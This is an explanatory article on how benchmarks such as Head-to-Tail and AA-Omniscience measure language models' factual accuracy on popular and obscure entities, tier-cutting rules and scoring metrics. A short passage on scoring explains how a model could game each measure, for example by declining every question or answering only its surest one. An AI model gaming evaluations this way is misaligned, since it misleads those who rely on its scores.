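# Measuring language models' factual accuracy on head, torso and tail entities

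## What popularity tiers are and why a single average can mislead

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large body of text to predict which word comes next. It picks up many facts in training, and researchers estimate how many by asking it sets of factual questions called benchmarks. For some benchmarks, they sort the people, places and works in the questions into three popularity groups, or tiers, and report a separate score for each. The head contains the most popular, the torso those of middling popularity, and the tail the obscure ones.

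"Where was the basketball player Michael Jordan born?" is a question about a head entity, as Jordan is among the most famous athletes alive. "Who produced *The Faculty*?" is about a torso entity, a 1998 American horror film with a cult following. "What is the profession of Tj Singh, who worked on the 2012 film *John Carter*?" is about a tail entity. Singh works in visual effects, where people rarely become household names. *Head-to-Tail* was the first benchmark built to compare all three tiers. For it, Sun, Xu and colleagues (2023) put the question about Singh to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and got the wrong answer, "actor".

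An entity's general fame is only a rough guide to its tier, because each benchmark ranks entities by its own popularity measure and sets its own cutoffs between tiers. The measure may be traffic, such as page views, votes or citations, or density, meaning the number of facts or works on record. *TailNLG* (2026), a test of how well models put database records into words, has only two tiers. London and Google are in the head, and Doğan Güzel, a Turkish cartoonist, is in the tail.

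### Entities, facts and closed-book questions

An entity is a particular person, place, organisation, work or other named thing. Different entities can share a name. For example, "Buffalo" can mean a city in New York State or its football team. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025), a set of tools for tracing facts through training text, distinguishes the two by their identifiers in Wikidata, a public database of facts linked to Wikipedia.

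Databases of this kind store each fact as a triple of subject, relation (called the predicate in some papers) and object, such as (Dante Alighieri, place of birth, Florence). To turn a triple into a test item, researchers write a template such as "In what city was [subject] born?", fill in the subject and hold back the object as the reference answer. For the PopQA benchmark, introduced in *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) wrote 16 templates by hand and produced about 14,000 questions from them. Sun and colleagues used 423 templates to produce the 18,171 questions in Head-to-Tail. They drew the same number of head, torso and tail questions from each template, so the tiers differ in their entities but not in their wording or mix of relations.

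Tiers rank entities, and a well-known entity can have little-known facts attached to it. Trinity College, Oxford, is well known, but few people could name its sister college. The reference answer in Head-to-Tail is Churchill College, Cambridge, but GPT-4 answered Balliol. A model may therefore do badly on a head question because little of its training text states the fact, as happens with tail questions.

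Nearly all tests in this field use closed-book questions, which the model must answer without documents or search. Its correct answers must therefore come from its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers call the facts a model can produce this way its parametric knowledge. The tests exclude search because a model could otherwise look up facts such as Singh's film credits, and its score would mix what it has learned with what the search engine has found.

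Nobody can read a list of known facts off a model's weights. Sun and colleagues state that they only approximate a model's knowledge by its accuracy, the share of all questions it answers correctly. They chose short, plainly worded questions because models understand them well and tend to give the same answer each time. They also warn that a wrong answer doesn't necessarily mean the model lacks the fact, since it can hold a fact in its weights and still generate something else.

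### Why most entities are in the tail

People spread their attention very unevenly across entities. When entities are ranked from most to least popular, popularity drops steeply at first, then declines slowly through a long stretch of entities that hardly anyone looks up. This pattern is roughly a power law, in which the popularity of the entity at rank *r* is proportional to 1/*r*<sup>*a*</sup>, and a larger *a* means a steeper drop. When *a* equals 1, the second entity gets half as much attention as the first, the tenth gets a tenth and the thousandth gets a thousandth. If a million entities followed this rule exactly, the top 70 or so would get a third of all attention, the next 8,000 or so would get another third, and the remaining 99 per cent of entities would share the last third.

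Real figures can be more lopsided than that. Sun and colleagues ranked about 7.5 million film and television titles on IMDb, an online film database, by the number of votes each had received from users. The top 767 titles accounted for a third of the votes, and the next 4,113 for another third. The last third was spread over 7,536,482 titles, or 99.94 per cent of the list. The average head title had received roughly 10,000 times as many votes as the average tail title. Measuring popularity by density, the number of facts recorded about an entity, gives a less lopsided split. In DBpedia, a database of facts extracted from Wikipedia, the tail held 83 per cent of entities by this measure.

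The text models learn from has a similar shape. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026), a survey of the field, reports that in web text a small fraction of facts recur constantly and most appear rarely. We expect popularity to matter because a model has many chances to learn where Michael Jordan was born and perhaps a handful to learn what Tj Singh does for a living.

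Popularity only approximates how often an entity appears in a model's training text. Mallen and colleagues used Wikipedia page views because counting those appearances directly takes a lot of computation and is prone to error, and because the developers of some models, including GPT-3, had not released their training text. They acknowledge that page views change over time and may not match how often people write about an entity. For example, a person whom many readers look up on Wikipedia may rarely be mentioned elsewhere.

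### Two models with the same average

Suppose two models each answer 3,000 questions, 1,000 from each tier. Model A correctly answers 600 head questions, 300 torso questions and no tail questions. Model B correctly answers 300 questions in each tier.

| | Head | Torso | Tail | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 30% | 0% | 30% |
| Model B | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

Each has answered 900 questions correctly, so a report that gave only the average would make them look equal. But A is twice as reliable as B on questions about famous people and useless on questions about a minor cartoonist or a small village, where B still answers almost one in three correctly. A's scores are what one would expect of a model that learns facts in proportion to how often it reads them. B's flat scores would be harder to explain. Either the model has learned rare facts as well as common ones, or it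 can guess the answers equally well in every tier.

Real models have so far looked more like A, though less extreme. GPT-4, for instance, scored 31 per cent overall on Head-to-Tail, with 40 per cent for head entities, 33 for torso and 19 for tail.

An overall score also depends on the mix of questions. If 80 per cent of them concerned the head, 15 per cent the torso and 5 per cent the tail, A would score 52.5 per cent and B would stay at 30. A would now look far better, although neither model had changed, and its complete failure in the tail would lower its overall score by only five points.

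Badhe and colleagues connect this to a problem that medical researchers call hidden stratification. A program that reads scans can be highly accurate overall while consistently missing a rare but aggressive cancer, because there are too few such cases to noticeably change the overall accuracy. The usual remedy is to report results by subgroup, as popularity tiers do for factual questions. The survey adds that public leaderboards, which rank models by score, rarely break down results this way.

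### How older question sets missed the tail

The 80/15/5 mix is invented, but the best-known question sets of the late 2010s were also weighted toward popular entities. Natural Questions consists of queries people typed into Google, and people mostly search for things they have heard of. Mallen and colleagues checked the Wikipedia page views of its entities and found that highly popular subjects dominated. They found this even though they plotted only the least popular entity when a question mentioned several, which should have made the set look more obscure than counting the main subjects would.

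TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, has a similar gap. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2023) measured it differently, using training text. They searched the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of mainly English text used to train several open models, for "relevant documents", which mention both the entity in the question and the entity in the answer. For the question about Dante's birthplace, a relevant document mentions both Dante and Florence. Most TriviaQA questions are about facts with between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents.

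That range leaves out most of what is rare. Kandpal and colleagues also discarded every question for which they found no relevant document, because they assumed that a zero count probably reflected an error in matching names to entities. Any TriviaQA questions about facts absent from the Pile would therefore be missing from the count.

According to Badhe and colleagues, newer and widely used general tests such as MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, still favour the head. Their makers often draw on human exams and Wikipedia-based trivia, which seldom cover local history or specialised technical detail. A high score on such a test is good evidence that a model knows popular facts, but very weak evidence that it knows less popular ones.

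Research on tail entities began with document retrieval. In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built EntityQuestions to test programs that find documents, and found that a leading type, the dense retriever, did well on common entities and poorly on rare ones. In 2022, Kandpal and colleagues first circulated their document counts, and PopQA extended the research to what models can answer unaided. Head-to-Tail added its three tiers in 2023. By 2026, researchers were testing whether tail facts are absent from a model or only hard for it to recall.

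### What a low tail score can mean

A low tail score can mean that the model lacks the facts, fails to recall them, declines to answer, or faces bad questions. Each problem lowers accuracy by the same amount, but the remedies are very different. A model that lacks facts needs more training text or more capacity to store them, whereas one that cannot recall facts it has stored needs better ways to recall them.

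In *Ignorance Is Shared, Knowledge Is Private*, Aijaz, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) argue that when a model fails on a fact, the fact is usually missing from the model. They asked five models with downloadable weights about 791,060 facts about Arab culture, eight times each in Arabic and in English, and most of the facts stayed out of reach for every model. When a model failed on a fact, the right answer usually appeared in none of the eight attempts, which they take as a sign that the model had not stored it. This inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a stored fact that the question fails to elicit would produce the same eight failures. They concede that for practical purposes they need not decide between the two explanations.

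Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) offer the rival explanation in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. A model may correctly answer that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, yet fail when asked which famous band played its first gig there. They count the fact as encoded, because the model can reproduce it in the context of the text where it originally appeared, and treat the failure as one of recall. They find that the strongest models encode most of the rare facts in their sample of Wikipedia but often cannot recall them. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) add that models can recall otherwise practically inaccessible facts by writing out some reasoning before they answer, even when the question doesn't require step-by-step reasoning. The studies behind the two explanations tested different models on different facts, so each explanation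 could be right for the models and facts it was based on.

Refusals also make the score harder to interpret. Sun and colleagues told models to reply "unsure" when they did not know, but neither an "unsure" nor a false answer counts towards accuracy. How readily a model declines may have little to do with what it knows. When Llama 3.1, the smallest model that Aijaz and colleagues tested, could not supply a fact, it expressed doubt 51.5 per cent of the time in Arabic and 5 per cent in English.

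Finally, the question may be at fault. Most benchmarks accept one answer per fact, but sources sometimes disagree. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions on which published accounts conflict. For example, some sources give Mother Teresa's birth date as 26 August 1910 and others as 27 August. A test with a single reference answer would mark one of those dates wrong, even if the model had reproduced its source exactly.

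## How benchmarks rank entities and cut them into tiers

An entity's tier depends on the popularity measure and the rule for cutting the ranked list. In Head-to-Tail, Sun and colleagues used several popularity measures but cut every list by the same rule, so the benchmark shows how much the measure alone can matter.

### How Head-to-Tail ranks and cuts

Sun and colleagues drew on five databases. They used DBpedia for general-knowledge questions, IMDb for films and television, and Goodreads, a website where readers rate books. For academic research they used the Microsoft Academic Graph (MAG), which records publications and citations, and DBLP, a computer science bibliography.

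Head-to-Tail ranks entities by traffic where a database recorded it. A film's score is its number of votes on IMDb, whether high or low, and a book's score is its number of ratings on Goodreads. For articles, journals and conferences in MAG, the score is the number of citations. IMDb users vote on titles, not people, so a person's score is the total number of votes for the titles that person is known for. For the other two databases, Head-to-Tail uses density, which is the number of works a scholar has written in DBLP and the number of facts that contain an entity in DBpedia.

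They then sorted each list from most to least popular and added up the scores from the top. Entities went into the head until the running total reached a third of the whole list's score, into the torso until it reached two thirds, and into the tail after that. In symbols, if the ranked scores are *p*<sub>1</sub> ≥ *p*<sub>2</sub> ≥ … ≥ *p*<sub>N</sub>, the entity at rank *r* has the cumulative share

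*C*(*r*) = (*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>r</sub>) / (*p*<sub>1</sub> + … + *p*<sub>N</sub>).

Entities are ranked from most to least popular, and *C*(*r*) is the share of total popularity held by the top *r* entities. The entity at rank *r* belongs to the head if *C*(*r*) is at most 1/3, to the torso if *C*(*r*) is above 1/3 but at most 2/3, and otherwise to the tail. Each tier therefore holds about a third of the total popularity, but the tiers can contain different numbers of entities.

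Sun and colleagues illustrate the rule with 12 entities, labelled A to L. A has a score of 8, B has 4, C and D have 2 each, and the remaining eight have 1 each. The scores add up to 24, so a third is 8. A reaches that total alone, so it is the only entity in the head. B, C and D bring the running total to 16 and form the torso, and E to L are the tail.

The scores in this example divide evenly into thirds. If A's score were 9, the total would be 25 and a third of it 8.33, so A alone would exceed the first cut. A strict reading of the rule would then put A in the torso and leave the head empty. In a list of millions, a single entity at the boundary makes no practical difference.

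They ranked and cut each type of entity separately, with these results:

| Entities | Popularity measure | Number ranked | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb titles | Votes | 7.54 million | 0.01% | 0.05% | 99.94% |
| IMDb people | Votes for their titles | 7.23 million | 0.48% | 1.21% | 98.31% |
| Goodreads books | Ratings | 137,000 | 2.31% | 5.35% | 92.35% |
| MAG articles | Citations | 260.5 million | 0.70% | 3.60% | 95.70% |
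| MAG conferences | Citations | 15,800 | 1.63% | 6.12% | 92.25% |
| MAG journals | Citations | 49,000 | 0.46% | 2.58% | 96.96% |
| DBLP scholars | Works written | 3.26 million | 2.44% | 15.36% | 82.20% |
| DBpedia entities | Facts | 7.96 million | 1.30% | 15.77% | 82.93% |

IMDb titles have the most uneven tier sizes, while the two lists ranked by density, DBLP scholars and DBpedia entities, have the largest torsos. Because the three tiers have roughly equal total scores, the larger a tier is, the lower its average score. The average head entity in DBpedia appears in about 64 times as many facts as the average tail entity, and the average head title in IMDb has close to 10,000 times as many votes as the average tail title. For Goodreads, which is also ranked by traffic, the ratio is only about 40. A drop in accuracy from head to tail therefore spans a much wider range of popularity for films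 than for books.

An entity in the head also isn't necessarily famous. MAG's head contains 1.8 million articles, most of which are likely familiar only to specialists. They are popular by the standards of academic articles, which few people outside universities ever look up.

### From ranked lists to questions

Of Head-to-Tail's 423 templates, 393 are for DBpedia, 13 each are for films and academic research, and four are for books. Sun and colleagues wrote the templates for the specialist domains by hand. For DBpedia, they gave ChatGPT a few facts that shared a relation, such as three musicals and their composers, and asked it to draft a question with a blank for the subject. They then proofread the drafts and corrected them where necessary.

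The questions for each template are drawn equally from the three tiers, with about 1,000 questions per tier in each specialist domain and about 3,000 per tier from DBpedia. *CommonWhy* (2026), a set of questions that combine facts about entities with common sense, is similarly balanced because its popular and obscure halves come from the same set of commonsense rules.

Questions are balanced across tiers but not across relations. Each DBpedia template produced about 23 questions on average, while each book template produced 750. One book relation therefore counts as much in the overall score as about 32 DBpedia relations.

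Sun and colleagues removed four kinds of attributes that make poor questions for any entity. They dropped attributes that were too vague, such as DBpedia's "see also", and those whose values change, such as the last rocket launched from a site. They also dropped attributes specific to the database, such as a film's average rating on IMDb, and those without a text answer, such as pictures. If a fact had several correct answers, such as a book with two authors, they listed them all. If a name might be ambiguous, they added a detail such as the year of publication.

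New entities have had little time to attract votes or citations, so a low score may reflect their age. A model may also have finished training before they existed. Sun and colleagues therefore kept only entities dating from 2020 or earlier in IMDb, MAG and DBLP, and from 2015 or earlier in Goodreads. They did not filter DBpedia, where most entities have no usable date, but a pilot study suggested very few DBpedia questions required knowledge of anything after 2020.

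The date filter works better for films than for research articles. The IMDb data was downloaded in May 2023, so a film released at the end of 2020 had had more than two years to collect votes. The copy of MAG dates from September 2021, so an article published at the end of 2020 had had less than nine months to collect citations, which usually build up slowly. Some recent articles in the tail may well have become highly cited since.

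### Other ways to cut a ranked list

A simpler method is to set a fixed cutoff and call every entity below it tail. *Self-RAG* (2023), which presents a method for looking up documents only when a model needs them, tests models on 1,399 PopQA questions about entities with fewer than 100 Wikipedia page views a month. *KARLA* (Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger, 2026) uses the same subset and cites *Self-RAG* for it, but gives the limit as 100 views a week, or more than 400 a month. The monthly figure is almost certainly right, because PopQA records monthly views, according to *When Not to Trust Language Models*, and two of the researchers who built PopQA also worked on *Self-RAG*.

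The threshold for long-tail entities can vary even within a single paper. *RPDR* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of document retrieval, divides the entities in PopQA and EntityQuestions by frequency into "long-tail" (10 to 100), "infrequent" (100 to 10,000) and "frequent" (above 10,000). But the extra training questions it generates about long-tail entities can cover any entity with fewer than a million page views a month. An entity with 50,000 monthly views would therefore qualify as long-tail for training, though it is far too popular for the long-tail group in the test.

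Other researchers take a fixed share of the ranked list. Calderon and colleagues compare facts from the most and least viewed fifths of their Wikipedia pages. *ShadowBench* (2026), a benchmark on forgetting in language models, compares the top and bottom tenths. Leaving out the middle makes a difference between the groups easier to detect, but it cannot show whether accuracy falls steadily with popularity or drops suddenly at some point. *CommonWhy* divides all its entities into two halves.

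*Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) ranks entities by the number of statements recorded in Wikidata and divides them into three groups, which were meant to grow exponentially as popularity falls, to imitate a long tail. The most popular group has 50 or more statements per entity and contains 5 per cent of the entities, the middle group has 20 to 49 and contains 33 per cent, and the least popular has fewer than 20 and contains 62 per cent. The growth is only loosely exponential, because the middle group is almost seven times the size of the top one but the bottom group is less than twice the size of the middle one.

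For *TailNLG*, Draetta, Oliverio and colleagues ranked 20,000 Wikidata entities in each category, such as artists, by the number of claims recorded about them. Following the Pareto principle, or 80/20 rule, they put the top 20 per cent in the head, on the assumption that these entities account for 80 per cent of the claims. They set the cutoff separately for each category because some categories have far more claims per entity than others. Tail entities also had to have a Wikipedia page in only one of the benchmark's three languages, English, Italian and Spanish.

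### The same twelve entities under different rules

Applying some of these rules to the 12 entities from Head-to-Tail gives tails of very different sizes.

| Rule | Head | Middle | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cumulative thirds | A | B, C, D | E to L |
| Top 20 per cent of entities, then the rest | A, B | none | C to L |
| Equal halves | A to F | none | G to L |
| Top and bottom fifths | A, B | C to J (unused) | K, L |

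The tail has eight members under the first rule, ten under the second, six under the third and two under the fourth (a fifth of 12 is 2.4, rounded down to two). The last two rules also separate entities with identical scores. E to L all have a score of 1, but E and F are in the upper half and G to L in the lower half, and K and L are in the bottom fifth only because of their place in the alphabet. Ties like these are likely in real lists too, since many obscure entities have the same small number of votes or facts.

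Another problem with the Pareto rule is that A and B, the top 20 per cent of entities, hold only 12 of the 24 points, which is 50 per cent rather than 80. To reach 80 per cent, the head would need at least four of the entities with a score of 1. All eight of those are tied, so a cutoff by score would include them all and leave no tail. The rule gives a clear answer only if the scores follow an 80/20 pattern.

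The choice of rule can also change a model's results. For example, a model might correctly answer one question each about A, B, C and D but fail on all the others. With cumulative thirds, it scores 100 per cent in the head and zero in the tail. The 20 per cent rule moves C and D into the tail, which raises the tail score to 20 per cent. With equal halves, the tail score is zero again, but the head score falls to 67 per cent because the head also includes E and F.

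Fixed thresholds, unlike the other rules, depend on absolute numbers. Suppose each point stands for 50 page views a month. E to L then have 50 views each, which is below PopQA's limit of 100, so they form the tail. If every entity's page views doubled, E to L would have exactly 100 each and the tail would be empty. The other rules would give the same tiers as before, because each entity's rank and share of the total would be unchanged. A fixed threshold has the advantage of meaning the same thing in any benchmark that uses the same measure over the same period, whereas the top fifth of a list depends on what else is in the list.

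Which entities are in the list also depends partly on filters applied before ranking. Giordano and Razniewski exclude entities with fewer than ten Wikidata statements or an article shorter than 2,000 characters, and they use a language model to reject any that seem uninformative or ambiguous. *ShadowBench* requires at least 15 sentences of text and a standard summary box, so even the entities in its bottom tenth have reasonably full articles. These filters ensure that there is something to ask about and a reliable answer to check against, but they also remove the most obscure entities. A good score on such a tail is therefore weak evidence about entities that have only a line or two on record.

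### What popularity measures capture and miss

Most popularity measures are easy-to-compute proxies for how often an entity appeared in a model's training data, and each can rank an entity too high or too low.

Votes, ratings and citations show how many users of a particular website, or researchers in a particular field, have paid attention to something. They are easy to collect where a database already publishes them, but they exist for only a few types of entity. They also reflect the interests of one community, so a scholar whom every specialist cites may be unknown to everyone else, and a novel loved in a country where few people use Goodreads will look obscure.

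IMDb's scores for people can mislead because a person receives all the votes of the film they are known for, whether or not the public has heard of them. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4 could not answer some of the most popular tenth of the head questions about films, even when told to guess. One asked for the year in which Debbi Datz-Pyle, known for *The Matrix*, had died. They take such failures as further evidence that language models are bad at memorising facts, but this one may show only that a little-known person was ranked as popular because of the film's votes.

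Wikipedia page views cover far more types of entity, and researchers can download them through Wikipedia's API. But the counts rise and fall with the news. Near the bottom of the list, a small rise can change an entity's tier. A retired footballer who usually gets 60 views a month would leave PopQA's tail if a television appearance brought in 50 more. Averaging over a year would smooth out these spikes, though a death or a scandal could still lift an entity well above its usual rank.

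Counting facts avoids most of these short-term swings, because a database grows slowly. Density often goes with fame, as Sun and colleagues note, because the more popular a person is, the more people tend to know about them. But the two can differ widely. In DBLP, a scholar with 200 little-read papers outranks one who wrote a single landmark article. In DBpedia, an entity gets a point for every fact that contains it, including facts about other entities, so a country can gain a point from each town within its borders.

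Wikidata's coverage also reflects its editors' interests, and Draetta and colleagues point out that women and people from outside the West are under-represented among those editors. They concede that a purely numerical definition of the tail may overlook cultural reasons for an entity's obscurity. Their language filter checks only English, Italian and Spanish, so a person with a long and much-read article in Turkish could still pass as obscure. A model trained on plenty of Turkish text might answer questions about that person correctly, and its answers would then be mistaken for knowledge of the tail.

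EntityQuestions counts how many times other Wikipedia pages link to an entity's page. This count is closer to how often people write about something than to how often they read about it. But Wikipedia's style guide advises editors to link only the first mention in an article, so a biography that names a city 20 times may add only one link to the city's count. Gottesman and colleagues found about 400 million references to entities in English Wikipedia, including pronouns and phrases such as "the team", and 115 million of them were links.

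*ShadowBench* scores each entity by a weighted sum of its monthly page views, number of references and article length. A news spike affects this score less than it affects page views alone, because the number of references and article length barely change. But somebody has to choose the weights, and an entity with a short article that many people read can get the same score as one with a long article that few people open.

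The most direct approach is to count mentions in the training text. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) counts each entity's name and aliases in the text used to train OLMo, a model with public training data. GPT-4.1 first removed misleading aliases, such as "us" for the United States, which would have matched every use of the pronoun. Identifying entities by context is more accurate but takes much more computation. Gottesman and colleagues needed five days on eight high-end graphics processors to do it for English Wikipedia, which is about a thousandth of the size of the text used to train the later OLMo 2. At that rate, processing all of OLMo 2's training text would take the same processors about 15 years.

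A check that takes less work is to test whether models respond differently to the tiers. Draetta and colleagues measured how well several models could predict the names of entities, using perplexity, which is higher when text is harder for a model to predict. Tail names had higher perplexity than head names, which the researchers take as support for their tiers. This suggests that the tail names are less familiar to models, but perplexity also depends on spelling. A name made of common English words will be easier to predict than a rare foreign surname, even if both people are equally obscure.

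### Ranking relations instead of entities

Relations also differ in how common they are. A database may contain millions of birthplaces and only a handful of sister colleges. Sun and colleagues tested whether models do worse on rare relations, as they do on rare entities. They ranked DBpedia's relations by the number of facts that use each one, cut the list in the same way as before, and sorted the existing questions into the new tiers. The head received 72 questions, the torso 450 and the tail 8,610. Because the head had so few questions, they merged it with the torso.

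GPT-4 correctly answered 42.9 per cent of the questions about head and torso relations and 36.8 per cent of those about tail relations. ChatGPT did better on tail relations, with 22.3 per cent against 18.6 per cent. Sun and colleagues found no consistent trend across 16 models, and GPT-4's gap of six points was the largest. On the same DBpedia questions, GPT-4's accuracy fell by 20 points between head and tail entities.

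Still, 13 of the 16 models did at least slightly better on the more common relations, so a weak effect remains possible. The test could not have settled this, because the 522 questions in the merged group come from only about 22 relations, at about 23 questions per template. A few unusually easy or hard relations could shift every model's result at once.

Sun and colleagues offer two reasons for the lack of a trend. One is that a relation's name usually makes its meaning clear, so a model can understand a question about a rare relation without having seen many examples. The other is that databases tend to record rare relations mainly for popular entities, which models have read more about. The second reason fits their test poorly. They drew equal numbers of head, torso and tail entities for every template, so popular entities should be no more common in questions about rare relations than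 in the rest.

The ranking itself may be a better explanation. A relation can be rare in a database because it applies to few things. Hardly any institutions have a sister college, for example, but a writer describing one that does may well mention the sister college. Ranking relations by their number of facts would put this one in the tail even if the training text stated it for almost every college that has one.

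## How answers are scored and tier scores combined

Once researchers have sorted their questions into tiers, they put them to a model and mark each reply as correct, wrong or missing. A reply is missing if the model says it is unsure or gives no answer. Alongside accuracy (*A*), researchers can report the hallucination rate (*H*), which is the share of all questions with a wrong reply, and the missing rate (*M*), the share with none. Every question has exactly one of these outcomes, so

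*A* + *H* + *M* = 100%.

Sun and colleagues published all three rates for each tier of Head-to-Tail. GPT-4's results date from 2023, so they don't indicate what current models know, but they show how much a model's scores depend on the scoring method.

| GPT-4, 2023 | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Missing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 40.3% | 23.3% | 36.3% |
| Torso | 33.4% | 19.7% | 46.9% |
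| Tail | 19.0% | 15.9% | 65.1% |

GPT-4 gave fewer correct answers about obscure entities than about popular ones, but it also gave fewer wrong answers, because it answered "unsure" far more often.

### Five measures of the same answers

Someone who uses a model may care less about how many questions it can answer than about whether to believe the answers it gives. Accuracy when attempted measures this by leaving out the missing replies:

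accuracy when attempted = *A* / (*A* + *H*).

Of the questions GPT-4 attempted about head entities, it answered 40.3 / (40.3 + 23.3), or 63.4 per cent, correctly. The share was 62.9 per cent for torso entities and 54.4 per cent for tail entities. The tail share was only nine percentage points below the head share, although GPT-4's accuracy over all questions was less than half as high for the tail as for the head.

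Another measure is the share of a model's failures that are false statements rather than admissions that it doesn't know, *H* / (*H* + *M*). For GPT-4 this share was 39.1 per cent in the head, 29.6 in the torso and 19.6 in the tail, so the tail was its best tier by this measure.

A net score subtracts the wrong answers from the correct ones, giving *A* − *H*.

| Measure | Formula | Head | Torso | Tail |
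|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | *A* | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |
| Hallucination rate | *H* | 23.3 | 19.7 | 15.9 |
| Accuracy when attempted | *A* / (*A* + *H*) | 63.4 | 62.9 | 54.4 |
| Wrong answers as a share of failures | *H* / (*H* + *M*) | 39.1 | 29.6 | 19.6 |
| Net score | *A* − *H* | 17.0 | 13.7 | 3.1 |

Depending on the row, GPT-4's problem in the tail was severe, mild or absent. A model can also game each measure in a different way. If it replied "unsure" to every question, its hallucination rate and share of failures would both be zero, the best possible score. If it answered only the question it was surest of, and got it right, it would score 100 per cent on attempted questions. It could raise its accuracy through lucky guesses, though never by declining to answer. If a report gives both *A* and *H* for each tier, readers can work out the other measures themselves.

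### AA-Omniscience and a different hallucination rate

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) uses the share of failures and calls it the hallucination rate. The benchmark, from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. It has no popularity tiers, but its questions are meant to be hard enough that only an expert would know the answers.

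They sort replies into four grades: correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) and not attempted (*a*). One question asks for the heating value of a type of coal coke, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. From the number of replies with each grade, they calculate

hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

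Omniscience Index = 100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

The index is a net score from −100 to 100. Head-to-Tail has no grade for partially correct answers and counts them as wrong, so GPT-4's shares of 39, 30 and 20 per cent would probably be a little lower under the four-grade system.

Hallucination rates from AA-Omniscience and Head-to-Tail are not comparable because their denominators differ. When AA-Omniscience launched in November 2025, GPT-5 had an accuracy of 39 per cent and a hallucination rate of 81 per cent. That means it gave wrong answers to 81 per cent of the 61 per cent of questions it did not answer correctly, or about half of all questions.

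Claude 4.5 Haiku had a far lower hallucination rate, 26 per cent, but an accuracy of only 16 per cent. Jackson and colleagues put it among the models with "higher reliability" and GPT-5, at its lowest reasoning setting, among those with lower reliability. Yet the published rates imply that about 42 per cent of the answers Haiku gave were right, against 44 per cent for GPT-5 at its high setting. Haiku's hallucination rate was lower because it declined a much larger share of the questions it could not answer correctly.

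A model that knows very little can also have a low hallucination rate. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* page listed MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model by current standards, as having the lowest rate, 1 per cent. To get that rate, a model must decline or partially answer 99 per cent of the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The index has the same weakness to a lesser degree. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model that declined every question would score 0, which would have placed it fourth among the 36 models at launch. They add that this is rare in practice, as the most cautious model still attempted 42 per cent of the questions.

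Scores have risen a great deal since launch, when the best net score was 4.8, for Claude 4.1 Opus. In early November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page had Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68 per cent, and subtracting its net score from that shows that it answered 22 per cent of questions wrongly. Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11 per cent imply that it answered only about 59 per cent correctly, but it ranked above Fable because it got just 5 per cent or so wrong.

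The new scores aren't directly comparable with the old ones. For version 1.1, Artificial Analysis cut the set to 3,000 questions, removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and it corrected or added others. It also combines the measures differently in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of nine tests. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of that index, and 100 per cent minus the hallucination rate makes up another 5. A model that always declined to answer would get 5 of these 15 points, slightly more than the roughly 4.9 GPT-5 would have got with its launch results.

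### Deciding whether an answer is correct

All these measures depend on telling correct answers from wrong ones. Researchers usually use a program for this because they have thousands of questions and many models to test.

The simplest method is exact match, which accepts only an answer identical to the reference. It takes little compute and is predictable, but it rejects correct answers that are written differently. Sun and colleagues therefore wrote rules that add common variants to the reference answers, so that "W Shakespeare" also counts as William Shakespeare.

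Token overlap gives partial credit for shared words. Its usual form, token F1, combines precision, the share of the model's words that appear in the reference, with recall, here meaning the share of the reference's words that appear in the model's answer:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1, which measures word overlap, can give partial credit to wrong answers. One question in Head-to-Tail is where the computer scientist Josef Kittler received his PhD. The reference answer is "University of Cambridge, UK", and GPT-4 wrongly answered "University of Surrey". Two of GPT-4's three words are in the reference, so precision is 2/3. Two of the reference's four words are in GPT-4's answer, so recall is 1/2. The resulting F1 is 0.57. ROUGE-L, a related measure that also takes word order into account, gives the same score here.

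A language model can score answers by meaning instead of wording. For Head-to-Tail, Sun and colleagues gave ChatGPT each question, the reference answers and the tested model's reply, along with eight examples of correct judgments. In one example, the question is what Song Kang-ho's job was in the film *Parasite*, and the reference answer is "actor". The judge should accept the reply that he plays the patriarch of the Kim family, even though it doesn't contain the word "actor". In another, a book is credited to William Shakespeare and Roma Gill, and the judge should reject the reply "Roma Shakespeare".

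GPT-4's accuracy under three of these methods was as follows:

| Method | Head | Torso | Tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 31.1 | 25.6 | 13.4 |
| Token F1 | 37.2 | 30.9 | 17.1 |
| Language-model judge | 40.3 | 33.4 | 19.0 |

Scoring by exact match instead of the judge lowers GPT-4's head score by nine points. Those answers all then count as hallucinations, which raises its hallucination rate in the head from 23.3 to 32.6 per cent. The proportional fall from head to tail is similar under both methods, with the tail score at 43 per cent of the head score under exact match and 47 per cent under the judge. Both methods also rank the models in mostly the same order. The rank correlation between them averaged 0.92 across the combinations of tier and subject area, though it was 0.72 in one.

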